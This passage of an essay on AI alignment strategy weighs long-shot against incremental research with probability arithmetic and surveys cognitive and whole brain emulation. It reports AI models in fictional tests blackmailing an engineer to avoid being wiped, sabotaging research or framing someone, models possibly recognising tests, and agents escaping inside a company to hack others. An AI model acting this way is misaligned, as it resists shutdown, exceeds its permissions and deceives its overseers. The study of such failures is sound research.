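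Ladish preferred an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering, "play to your outs". A player who is far enough behind gains nothing by limiting her losses. She works out which cards, called her outs, could still win her the game, and plays so as to be ready if she draws one, even if she probably won't.

This sounds much like assuming that a favoured scheme will work, and Ladish saw the danger. He distinguished a comfortable improbability from something that has to go right for humanity to avoid extinction. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others probably won't happen in time. He thinks people who can't find an out should keep looking rather than settle for the nearest thing to one. In the comments he admitted that he knew of no outs himself, only some things an out might require.

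The distinction holds up mathematically. Suppose every route to survival needs a certain step, which will succeed with probability a if everything else goes right. If R is the probability that everything else does go right, the chance of survival is

S = a × R.

Raising a from 20% to 60% triples S, whatever R is. The people working on that step don't have to pretend that R is high. Now suppose that only one route needs the step, and that this route accounts for a fraction w of the total chance of survival. The same improvement then multiplies S by

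(1 − w) + 3w = 1 + 2w.

If w is 5%, the chance of survival rises by only a tenth.

But somebody has to know which steps every route needs. Joe Collman objected in the comments that a Magic player knows her outs, whereas "in reality, you do not." An apparent out may not be real, and the known outs may be a small fraction of those that exist. A person who plays only for the known ones can unknowingly ruin the others. Suppose the known out adds one percentage point to the chance of survival and the unnoticed ones add three in total. A drastic move that doubles the first figure and cuts the second by a third gains nothing.

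Another commenter noted that one possible out is for the next few turns to go better than expected, and that ordinary sensible play is usually the best way to take advantage of that. Another worry was that a hundred people playing to different outs would get in each other's way. Ladish answered that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people worked out what the outs were and played to them. That is probably true, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether they have found an out.

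### Which long shots are left

A correct calculation of expected value already allows for the chance that a scheme is useless. Suppose the scheme depends on an assumption that is true with probability q. If the assumption is true, the scheme adds g to the chance of survival, and if it is false the scheme adds nothing. The alternative project adds h₁ if the assumption is true and h₀ if it is false. The scheme is the better choice when

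q × g > q × h₁ + (1 − q) × h₀.

Yudkowsky's questioner in effect sets h₀ to zero. He says that nothing can help if his assumption is false, so he can ignore that case. If nothing can help in that case, q cancels out, and he should back the scheme whenever g is greater than h₁, even if q is tiny. The argument is valid, but he has no good reason to believe its premise. Suppose q is 2%, g is 40 percentage points, and the alternative adds one point whether or not the assumption is true. If he looks only at the worlds where the assumption is true, he compares 40 points with one. Over all the possible worlds, the scheme adds 0.8 points on average, which is less than the alternative's one point.

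Yudkowsky's essay argues that desperate people get the four numbers wrong, so somebody who already knew all four would learn nothing from it. He says desperate people overstate q because they have lost track of their assumptions, treat h₀ as zero because they can't imagine what else might help, and forget that a scheme can do damage when its assumption is false.

This reply differs from the familiar complaint that expected value gives too much weight to tiny probabilities. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, considers a donation with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making speculative research succeed. Expected value can still favour the donation if enough lives depend on the result. Yudkowsky gives full credit to a project that doubles a minute chance of survival, but he distrusts the people who estimate such chances. A reader of *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on why it can be reasonable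 to choose an option that will predictably lose, raised the related doubt that it's much harder to be sure a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives is really 1% than to be 99.9% certain of saving one, which must rest on a clear and robust reason.

A person can accept all of this and still support a long shot, as Yudkowsky did in the comments on his own essay. Someone asked whether an organisation should put a lot of resources into cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses who could later work on AI safety. "Sure, why not," he replied. "Sounds dignified to me."

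In his August 2026 *FAQ* on reprogenetics and AI timelines, Benson-Tilsen argues for human intelligence amplification by saying that outs are scarce and that this is one of them. He concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AI capable of taking over arrives within 15 years. He multiplies the benefit by his estimate of the probability that such AI will arrive later, rather than assuming that it will. Yudkowsky's questioner failed to discount the benefit in this way.

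Another of his arguments is weaker. He gives less priority to the case where such AI arrives in five years, because that case has few outs unless alignment is easy. This makes h₀ very small, and Collman's objection applies because there may be outs that nobody has noticed.

Incremental researchers can make convenient assumptions too, most obviously that methods that work on today's models will work on superhuman ones. Raemon warns them as well. In strategy games, he has often improved his position by 10 units and felt he was making progress, then found that the next stage required 100.

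### When log odds give two answers

Log odds are useful for comparing definite improvements. Christiano, who rejected most of the essay's factual claims, liked this part. He imagined a major advance in alignment that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano's odds of survival would rise from 4:1 to 9:1 and Yudkowsky's from 1:99 to 2:98. Both would think the advance roughly doubled the odds, so they could agree about the value of the research despite disagreeing about almost everything else. In percentage points, they would seem to disagree badly about how much it helped.

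For gambles, however, "maximise the log odds" can mean two things. A commenter on the essay compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a plan equally likely to make the chance 0.1% or 1%. The results below use natural logarithms.

| | The gamble | A certain 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of survival | 0.55% | 0.5% |
| Log odds of the average chance | −5.20 | −5.29 |
| Average of the log odds | −5.75 | −5.29 |

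The gamble comes out better if we average the probabilities before taking the log odds, and clearly worse if we take the log odds of each outcome before averaging. The first method always ranks options by their chance of survival, because log odds rise whenever probability does. In the earlier even gamble of moving up or down by 2, the average of the log odds stays at −5, but the log odds of the average chance rise to about −3.7.

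Averaging the log odds can also make useful information look harmful. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.55%, and a free test would reveal whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%. The test wouldn't change humanity's prospects, and the answer might be useful. Yet taking it would lower the expected log odds from −5.20 to −5.75, so somebody who cared only about that average would pay to avoid finding out. If the test had any chance of showing that survival was impossible, the expected log odds would be minus infinity.

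Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a guide to short-term play, but that the long-term aim is the probability itself. He compared this to managing a gambling fund. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling the fund and a 49% chance of losing all of it has a positive average return. Someone who expects more good bets later should still refuse it, because they can't take those bets if they go bankrupt. After ten such bets, the average fund is 22% larger, but there is only about a 0.1% chance that any money is left.

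The reply is reasonable, but it makes the choice of measure depend on future opportunities. Researchers who expect many more chances to multiply the odds of survival should protect the odds they have, and the average of the log odds is a fair guide for them. The roulette player who needs $100 is in the opposite position and does best to make few bets. A programme such as whole brain emulation might use up most of the remaining time. People deciding whether to back it would have no comparable chance afterwards, so they should maximise the probability of survival, and by that measure the gamble in the table is the better choice.

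## The case for incremental empirical work even if failure is likely

Somebody who wants to maximise the probability of survival needs to consider which possible worlds that probability comes from. Someone who estimates it at 2.5% may think the chance is about the same however hard alignment turns out to be. The estimate may also be an average, from someone who thinks alignment is probably hopeless but might be only moderately hard, in which case humanity has an even chance of surviving. That person has a good reason to back ordinary empirical work, because their 2.5% comes from the worlds where alignment is moderately hard.

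### Where extra effort counts

Effort matters most if alignment is moderately difficult, because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle. A project that improves the odds of success by about 8% raises a 50% chance to 52%, but it adds almost nothing to a chance near zero and less than a tenth of a percentage point to a 99% chance.

Now consider a pessimist who gives middling difficulty a 5% probability. In those worlds humanity has a 50% chance, and in the other 95% ordinary work is useless. Her overall estimate of survival is 2.5%, which makes her a near-certain pessimist. A project that raises the chance of success in the middling worlds from 50% to 52% adds

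0.05 × 2 = 0.1 percentage points.

A long shot that costs the same and has a 0.1% chance of working in the hard worlds adds

0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 percentage points.

The incremental project scores higher, even though she is 95% sure it will achieve nothing. If the long shot would also save humanity in the middling worlds where ordinary work fails, it gains another 0.0025 points but still scores slightly lower.

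More generally, let w be the probability of middling difficulty, d the number of points the incremental project adds there, and q the long shot's percentage chance of working in the hard worlds. The incremental project is better when w × d is greater than (1 − w) × q, or

w > q/(d + q).

In the example, the break-even point is 4.8%. The table shows how many percentage points each project adds to the overall chance of survival as the numbers change.

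| Probability of middling difficulty | Incremental project (50% to 52%) | Long shot with a 0.1% chance | Long shot with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.060 | 0.60 |

A long shot with a 1% chance of success beats the incremental project unless the probability of middling difficulty is more than a third. The incremental project's effect matters just as much, and two percentage points is a lot to expect from one project. If it added only 0.2 points, it would beat the weaker long shot only if the probability of middling difficulty were, again, more than a third. The argument therefore doesn't show that incremental work is always the better bet.

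Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard alignment might be, running from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a notoriously difficult question in theoretical computer science. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, they face a steam-engine problem and will probably manage. He thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible, and is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. Money and organisation can decide the result of an Apollo-sized problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly thinks the company's approach looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

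These labels are imprecise. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* rightly points out that someone has to work out how hard each of the labelled problems is before placing alignment on the scale. A pessimist's 5% probability that alignment is of middling difficulty is a judgement, and small changes to it can reverse the answer.

### Doubting one's own pessimism

The pessimist might also be wrong about the whole picture. Suppose she gives middling difficulty only 1%, but concedes a 10% chance that better-informed colleagues, who give it 50%, are right. Her overall figure should then be

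0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%,

which is above the 4.8% break-even point. A modest amount of self-doubt is enough to change which project she should fund.

Several people have become much less worried, which gives her some reason for doubt. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. One commenter on *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* suggests that pessimists might have expected too much trouble because MIRI's researchers tried to list everything that could go wrong, as people responsible for security should, and fewer problems usually arise than such a list contains.

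But doubt strengthens the case for incremental work only if it makes middling difficulty more likely. If the optimists are right that alignment is easy, extra work adds less. At a 92–95% chance of survival, the project that improves the odds by 8% adds about half a percentage point instead of two. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job on this reasoning, telling Transformer there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The case for incremental work fits better with the view of Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who thinks the level of risk depends heavily on how hard people try.

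Hubinger has changed his mind about only part of the problem. In early 2024, he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up a model's initial training on text would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. By November 2025, he had lowered this to 1–5% because of the evidence. His highest estimate was 20–25%, for training that rewards models for results on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Power and resources help with nearly any such task, so the training could favour systems that seek them and hide their aims. He still worried most about this possibility because developers had barely begun to train models that way, so a pessimist can accept his lower estimate for initial training and remain mostly pessimistic.

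### Success without dignity

Ordinary work can help in middling worlds only if ordinary methods could be enough. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described how they might be. He called this "success without dignity," in answer to Yudkowsky. Even assuming that the alignment field would hardly grow and that nobody in it would have a surprising insight, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10%.

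In his scenario, developers first build AI that is roughly as capable as a human, and fairly simple measures keep it safe. Some AIs make the strongest case they can that another system is dangerous, and humans investigate a random sample of their arguments. Red teaming exposes bad behaviour, and developers train it away. With luck, developers also find a way to train on a model's internal states, for instance by penalising signs of dishonesty. A much more intelligent system could probably get round these measures, but a human-level one might not.

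Safe systems would then greatly outnumber dangerous ones, and many of them could do research. Karnofsky thought they might find a cheap alignment method that also works on more powerful AI. They might instead demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring, or become so good at fixing security flaws that people can contain even extremely capable systems. Any one of these could be enough, so safety research would not have to keep up with AI capabilities indefinitely. He compared imperfect safeguards to a bed net with holes, since someone sleeping under one won't necessarily get malaria.

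Pessimists reply that this covers only systems of roughly human level. A commenter on *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* writes that most of the risk comes from the overwhelming superintelligences that arrive a few years after the first AI able to transform the economy. Another points out that AI assistants also help the people who are making AI more capable, and expects those people to cause a disaster before anybody solves alignment. Karnofsky accepted that far stronger AI might follow human-level AI within months, but he thought a large AI workforce could do a lot in that time.

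His scenario is also out of date in one respect. He was somewhat reassured that the best models of 2023 had undergone very little reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Developers now use far more of it, so their training is closer to the kind Hubinger fears.

The most important step is getting AI to do alignment research, and there is now some evidence that it can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. For each one, the AI searched the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a target model, and tried to improve on the result. Its best methods significantly reduced the faults. They also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7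 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

That is an impressive result for Karnofsky's side, but Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that public benchmarks can already measure. No such benchmark exists for overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. Hubinger calls the plan to hand the hard parts of alignment to AI "a very good plan" but still thinks humans must work on those parts themselves. Otherwise, he argues, they will not know what they are asking the AI to do or whether it is doing it well. He adds that they may have to solve some of the hard problems before they can trust it at all.

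### How far alignment training carries over

Karnofsky's scenario also depends on whether good behaviour in training carries over to situations that nobody trained for. Some of the best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attempt to correct a fault in Anthropic's earlier models. In one fictional test, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer who is about to wipe it is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across this test and two others, in which it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

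The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

The team then tried training data that looked much less like the test: conversations in which a human user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These conversations worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the test, with one twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. Training on near-copies had improved scores on the test but not on separate audits.

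In other experiments, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Some of the models may have learned to recognise tests rather than to behave well. The blackmail scenario was published after the models' initial training, so they could not have read about it there, but a model may still notice that a situation looks staged. Some of the team's other results also suggest that the lessons were narrow. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even the later Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what it believed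 itself.

Anthropic has applied these techniques to every model it has released since Opus 4.5. Even so, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team at Anthropic is trying to improve the ordinary methods. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what a model writes.

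The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over much better than other training, and they don't fully understand why. Supporters of incremental work see this as a normal stage in solving an engineering problem. A team found a fault, tested explanations for it and discovered a method that helped in situations far from the training data. Researchers can measure even a failure to generalise and try to fix it.

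Pessimists point out that the method needed a test whose results humans could judge, and Hubinger agrees. He says the misaligned models developers have seen so far tend to state their bad reasoning openly, which makes them easy to catch and correct, and he expects more capable models to hide it better. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman. Kutasov and colleagues agree that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved.

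The events of 2026 have not settled the matter either. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. This is evidence against the view that existing training was adequate. But humanity survived, and researchers can study what happened, which is how Garriga-Alonso and others expect progress to occur. The incidents show that developers get second chances with AI of this strength, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone will get one with a superintelligence.

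### Whether the work aims at the whole problem

Some critics object, independently of these results, that much of the field has stopped trying to solve alignment. The dispute flared up over *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which announced a change of direction for a team at Google DeepMind. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer what happens inside AI models. It would now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and judge its progress by experiment. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help within 18 months.

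Richard Ngo objected that whole areas of AI safety do not even aim to solve misalignment. Some projects mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, while others use engineering to make models somewhat safer. Ngo wants more scientific work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance whether a method will succeed. He thinks engineering might still reduce the risk, but only with luck, and he worries that such work can easily do harm. He puts the chance of doom below 50%, so this view is not limited to people who are nearly certain of doom.

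Rohin Shah disagreed. He thinks that monitoring a model's reasoning, limiting the damage a misaligned model can do, and using AI to help humans supervise other AI could each make the difference between catastrophe and survival, even if nobody can be sure beforehand. He argued that most progress in the world comes from this kind of engineering. He also found Ngo's position odd, because if humanity is near the middle of the logistic curve, many things ought to improve its chances, including engineering.

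Shah makes a good point against Ngo, but it is weaker against somebody who is 95% sure that humanity is at the bottom of the curve. For that person, what matters most is whether a project could help in the middling worlds, and it may do so without aiming to solve the whole problem.

Incremental work can also address the hard parts. Hubinger recommends building "model organisms," models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study the problem and test fixes. He wants to use them to study training on long real-world tasks before that training becomes common. He also thinks interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is particularly useful. A more capable model can get better at pretending to be aligned during a test, but it won't necessarily get better at not thinking about the pretence. Even if researchers find no fix, they could produce evidence that persuades the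 rest of the world to take the hard problems seriously.

### Holding a portfolio of bets

The 2026 essay *Playing in the dark* argues that nobody can tell which of these approaches is working. It compares shaping the future of AI to poker, where an expert's advantage over a competent player is only about 5% of the money wagered. Over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands, luck overwhelms that advantage, and humanity gets only one hand. During the Vietnam War, American officials watched casualty statistics and kill ratios improve while they lost the war, and the essay warns that AI benchmarks could be just as misleading. It recommends making many different bets, as a venture capital fund does, including some that look like bad ideas, and sticking with them for years.

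This is only partly a defence of incremental work. If short-term results are as uninformative as the essay suggests, ordinary research loses much of its main advantage, which is that researchers can see whether it is working. The argument also doesn't justify funding every strange idea, since a venture capital fund can afford its many failures only because a few companies make enormous profits.

Diminishing returns are a better reason to diversify. Suppose a funder has ten equal grants to award. The first incremental grant adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, the second adds half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The first long-shot grant adds 0.095 points, and returns diminish in the same way. Putting all ten grants into incremental work adds 0.29 points, while splitting them equally adds about 0.45. Even if the first long-shot grant added only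 0.05 points, three of the ten should go to long shots.

For the field as a whole, then, a portfolio makes sense even if one sort of work is clearly better on average. A small donor does not need a portfolio, since she can give everything to whatever would do the most good given what others already fund. That might be a neglected programme such as human enhancement, or whichever project she has the skills to help. The field's portfolio can also include politics. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) began with different answers to that question and moved much closer as they exchanged arguments.

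Spreading effort too thinly also has drawbacks. *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* (2022) called for a "shotgun approach" that would attack the problem through politics, regulation, companies and mathematics at once. A commenter replied that a shotgun may work if alignment is five times harder than people hope, but that they will need a laser if it is 100,000 times harder. He was happy for researchers to try many approaches at first, provided they then dropped most of them. But they have few reliable tests for deciding which approaches to aligning superhuman AI to keep.

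## Cognitive emulation: AI built to reason as humans do

Cognitive emulation is the long shot closest to ordinary AI development, since its builders would use language models and other existing software. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* set out the idea in February 2023. The company wanted a system whose limits its builders could predict. It thought this was a much simpler goal than aligning a general AI directly, and a useful step towards full alignment.

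### What Conjecture proposed

"Emulation" here means reproducing the logic of human thought, without simulating neurons. Conjecture wanted systems that were "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Developers could implement a piece of reasoning with a neural network, conventional code or anything else, as long as it gave the outputs that a human mind logically would and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background.

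Conjecture used the term "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how. This includes most modern machine learning and a lot of human intuition. Mainstream developers give their systems new abilities by adding more Magic, whereas Conjecture wanted to use as little as possible and to record where each piece was and why it was necessary. It compared this approach to the programming language Rust, which by default prevents certain errors in how a program uses memory. Programmers can switch off that protection, but they have to label the section of code "unsafe," so anyone hunting for such errors knows where to look.

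Conjecture hoped that developers who understood the parts of a CoEm could predict what the whole system would be able to do, and so notice before it passed human level. By contrast, people discovered many of the abilities of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, only long after its release. Staying within the human range matters because laws and workplaces are already designed around roughly human abilities. As a test, Conjecture suggested that replacing the people in any arrangement with CoEms should leave it working much as before. CoEms would also take on new tasks as employees do, but without most human emotions and desires.

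The last step is to use these bounded systems. Conjecture thought they could greatly speed up research, including research on aligning superintelligence. In an interview about the plan, Leahy also described using them to produce enormous economic value and offer people whatever they wanted in return for not building general AI.

Like the mainstream plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, CoEm would use AI to do alignment research. But under CoEm, people would understand how their AI assistants worked before relying on them, instead of judging them mainly by their behaviour in tests.

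Cognitive emulation (CoEm) and whole brain emulation offer different grounds for trust. An uploaded person is still a black box, so trusting one means trusting that the copying process was accurate enough for the copy to act as the original would. A CoEm is meant to be trustworthy because people can inspect the finished system and see how it works. Its builders would not need to find a person of exceptionally good character to copy, but they would have to explain the reasoning that an upload inherits from the original person.

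### One task done two ways

Suppose a doctor wants a summary of the research on whether vitamin D prevents colds. She could ask a single end-to-end model, which would search for studies, choose some and write the summary. She can check its citations and numbers, but she can't see why it left a study out. If she asks, the model will give a plausible reason that may not be the real one.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes an alternative in which developers build the system component by component, train language models for narrow tasks, and use them sparingly. A human stays involved, and nobody trains the whole system as an autonomous agent.

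| Step | Who or what does it | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Set rules for including a study | The doctor | The written rules |
| Search a database and remove duplicates | Ordinary code | The search terms and full list of results |
| Decide whether each study fits the rules | A small language model | Each decision, with the sentence that supports it |
| Copy out sample sizes and results | A small language model | Each number beside the passage it came from |
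| Combine the results | Ordinary code | The statistical formula |
| Draft the summary | A small language model | Whether the draft matches the combined results |

Only the steps that use a language model contain Magic. If the summary gives the wrong number of participants, the doctor can trace the mistake to the copying step and fix that step without changing the others. The system is also limited in what it can do, because none of its parts can send an email or write new software, however well they read medical papers.

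The drawback is that somebody has to design six steps for a task the single model handles in one request, and a question about the history of vitamin D research would need different steps.

### Whether understood parts bound the whole

Even this small system can go wrong without any part obviously failing. Suppose there are 20 trials of equal size. Ten found that vitamin D cut colds by 20%, and ten found no effect. The trials that found no effect have vaguer abstracts, and the selecting model tends to reject vague abstracts. If it keeps nine of the successful trials and six of the others, the average benefit rises from 10% to 12%. Every number matches its source and the code calculates the average correctly, but the doctor gets an exaggerated answer. She would have to compare the rejected studies with the accepted ones to find out why.

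Larger systems are harder to check. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) retells a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database, which has millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands. Programmers therefore have to run millions of tests whenever they change one line. Leahy and Alfour, who founded Conjecture with Sid Black, argue that neural networks are even worse because nobody can test their parts separately. That is fair, but code that people write line by line can also become incomprehensible, as Oracle's did.

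Leahy and Alfour see the same danger in Voyager, a system they admire. Voyager uses the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft by writing short programs called skills, which later skills can reuse. The model acts in the game only through these programs, which people can read. Some are sensible, such as one for crafting a chest, but others, such as "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2," they consider badly designed. They want people to review such programs before they run, monitor them while they run and study the record afterwards. Those are good precautions as long as the reviewers can keep up with what the system writes.

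Understanding a system today may also be little help in predicting what it will learn to do. Three readers who spent a few hours on the 2023 proposal gave the example of scientists who completely understand a two-year-old's brain. They could say what she can do now, but not necessarily what she will be able to do at 30. Developers could avoid this by preventing a CoEm from learning while in use, but that would make it much less useful for research.

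One critic pointed out that running a single CoEm at human speed achieves about as much as hiring somebody. A thousand of them running a thousand times faster would do a million years of thinking every year, and nobody has experience of people like that. Leahy himself expected that an operator could easily make a CoEm superhuman by changing a few variables, and said that it would then no longer be safe. The limits therefore apply only as long as operators choose to keep them. Conjecture accepted this and said it aimed to shift the risk from misalignment to misuse.

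This is a serious problem for the last step of the plan. If alignment is too hard for even the best human scientists, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, human-level assistants can help only by being numerous or fast. Ten thousand of them working at human speed would be more like a large research institute than a superintelligence, so there may be a range of numbers and speeds at which they are useful but not dangerous, though nobody knows how wide that range is.

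Some readers also questioned how safe the human range is. One noted that humans lead the companies racing to build dangerous AI, so existing institutions are evidently not very good at restraining people. Another replied that food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times.

### How much human reasoning anyone can write down

Conjecture's chess example was an awkward choice. One reader of the proposal, an amateur player, described looking a few moves ahead but relying mostly on an opaque sense of which moves and positions were good. The player had developed this sense by playing many games and solving puzzles, and couldn't pass it on in words. AlphaZero, a program Google DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, seemed to this reader to work in much the same way. If so, a system that is good at chess for human reasons will be mostly Magic.

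Conjecture always allowed for some Magic. Developers can isolate intuition in one component and watch that component closely if it plays only a small part in a task. But if the task depends mostly on intuition, the equivalent of Rust's "unsafe" label will cover most of the program, and developers will learn very little from it.

Leahy and Alfour focus on tasks that a person could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to do reasonably well. These include much office work, but the intern also draws on years of unwritten knowledge to do them. Leahy and Alfour also consider a harder case, the techniques mathematicians use to find proofs, which spread mostly by word of mouth. Turning such intuitions into reusable software would be a major milestone for CoEm, and they do not claim to have reached it.

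Another objection is that AI researchers tried something similar before deep learning, with poor results. Developers can now use language models to fill the gaps that made those earlier systems fail, but the more gaps they fill this way, the less they understand the result.

### Whether a slower path can compete

Conjecture conceded that its method would be slower, again using chess as a comparison. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, took a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which relied more on Magic.

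One reader with a background in neuroscience expected CoEm to take 10–15 years and mainstream AI to become catastrophically dangerous within about five. He thought that finishing CoEm in two or three years would cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and guessed that Conjecture had a few million. He had in mind a closer model of the brain's circuits than Conjecture did, so his cost estimate may be too high, but his concern about time still applies. Someone else offered the sequencing of the human genome as a hopeful precedent, because a rival team started about seven years after the original project, used a faster technique and finished at about the same time. Conjecture, however, expected its own method to be slower.

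CoEm must also become useful before other AI becomes uncontrollable. To see how much timing matters, suppose there is a 20% chance that developers can build a CoEm capable of serious alignment research, a 10% chance that they finish in time if they can, and a 25% chance that its work then leads to survival. The chance of all three is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5%.

If a treaty delayed superintelligence long enough to raise the second figure to 80%, the result would be 4%. These numbers are invented, but with almost any plausible figures, a long delay would help CoEm more than a modest improvement in its design would.

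### The case for a programme that is all or nothing

Readers had trouble judging any of this because Conjecture withheld most of the technical details. It cited the race to build powerful AI, which a new way of building capable systems could have accelerated. Secrecy may have been the responsible choice, but it also prevented outsiders from finding mistakes. Several people asked for a concrete line of research or one example of an experiment. Another thought the proposal seemed like wishful thinking, since anyone who knew how to make humanlike systems without Magic would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

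One commenter's expectations of Conjecture fell sharply. The commenter thought small organisations are most useful when they produce things others can add to their own work, as Conjecture had done with its earlier interpretability research. CoEm had no such connection to other people's projects, so it would make a difference only if the company was extraordinarily successful.

Someone else replied that this was a reason to like the proposal. Research that will either achieve very little or succeed spectacularly tends to be neglected, and this commenter thought most really great things came from such bets. They added that, since nobody knew how to align AI, a proposal very different from the others and not obviously bad deserved some credit.

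That is close to the threshold argument for long shots, but even CoEm's best outcome might not be enough. A CoEm that worked perfectly would still be limited to human-level ability and would not by itself stop another company from building a superintelligence. Survival would depend on what people managed to do with the CoEm in the time available.

### The record so far

By December 2024, Leahy and Alfour had made CoEm the last of five phases in a plan for what they called "cognitive software." In the first phase, developers would get better tools for running programs that use language models, and in the second, a programming language designed for the purpose. The third phase was to combine many small programs without losing track of them. In the fourth, developers would teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time and see how it generalised. The fifth was to emulate human reasoning. Leahy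 and Alfour said they had already done a fair amount of work on the last two phases.

The products they described came from the first two. Tactics was an online platform where a developer could publish a working AI program with a single line of code, such as a request for a random fluffy mammal. CTAC was their programming language, which they called an early proof of concept. It borrowed ideas from the language of Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs. One command in that language tries a step and restores the previous state if the step fails, and they wanted similar control over language models. In the same month, Conjecture published guides to using Tactics to make a simple text game and a copy of Infinite Craft.

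For the fourth phase, they hoped to train an "empty" language model that had learned general patterns but no facts. Developers could then add facts one by one and track what the model inferred from each. This was too expensive, so the company worked on adjusting existing models instead. Leahy and Alfour called the research highly speculative, but they also claimed significant progress, without giving figures, and thought they knew how to finish it.

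Conjecture reported no experimental results for CoEm in the original proposal, the July 2023 introduction or the roadmap, including no test of whether a CoEm stayed within its predicted limits and no comparison with an end-to-end model on the same task. A text game is also far from an assistant that can do alignment research. After nearly two years, the company had published no evidence for its central claim, that developers can bound a system's abilities by keeping track of its parts. This doesn't show that CoEm is impossible, since the products Conjecture described were only early steps towards it.

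In March 2026, Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending. He is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a global ban on developing superintelligence and has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. He and Alfour had assumed in their roadmap that humanity would choose not to go straight for superintelligence, and he is now trying to bring that about.

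## Whole brain emulation: copying human minds into software

Whole brain emulation (WBE) would also produce an artificial mind that reasons as humans do, but its builders would copy the reasoning from a detailed scan of a person's brain instead of designing it. An accurate copy would have that person's memories, skills and values, so nobody would need to know how to write human values into software.

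*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either remember or know that it didn't. A simulation of a good person would not be enough for safety, because it might stop acting like that person in a situation that its training data didn't cover.

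### The safety case

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports ambitious technologies, gathered thirty researchers near Oxford to discuss emulation and AI risk. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives the basic argument that software based directly on human brains would be aligned with humans for that reason alone. People had usually assumed that emulation was a long way off, but many now expected powerful AI sooner, and the organisers wanted to know whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation too.

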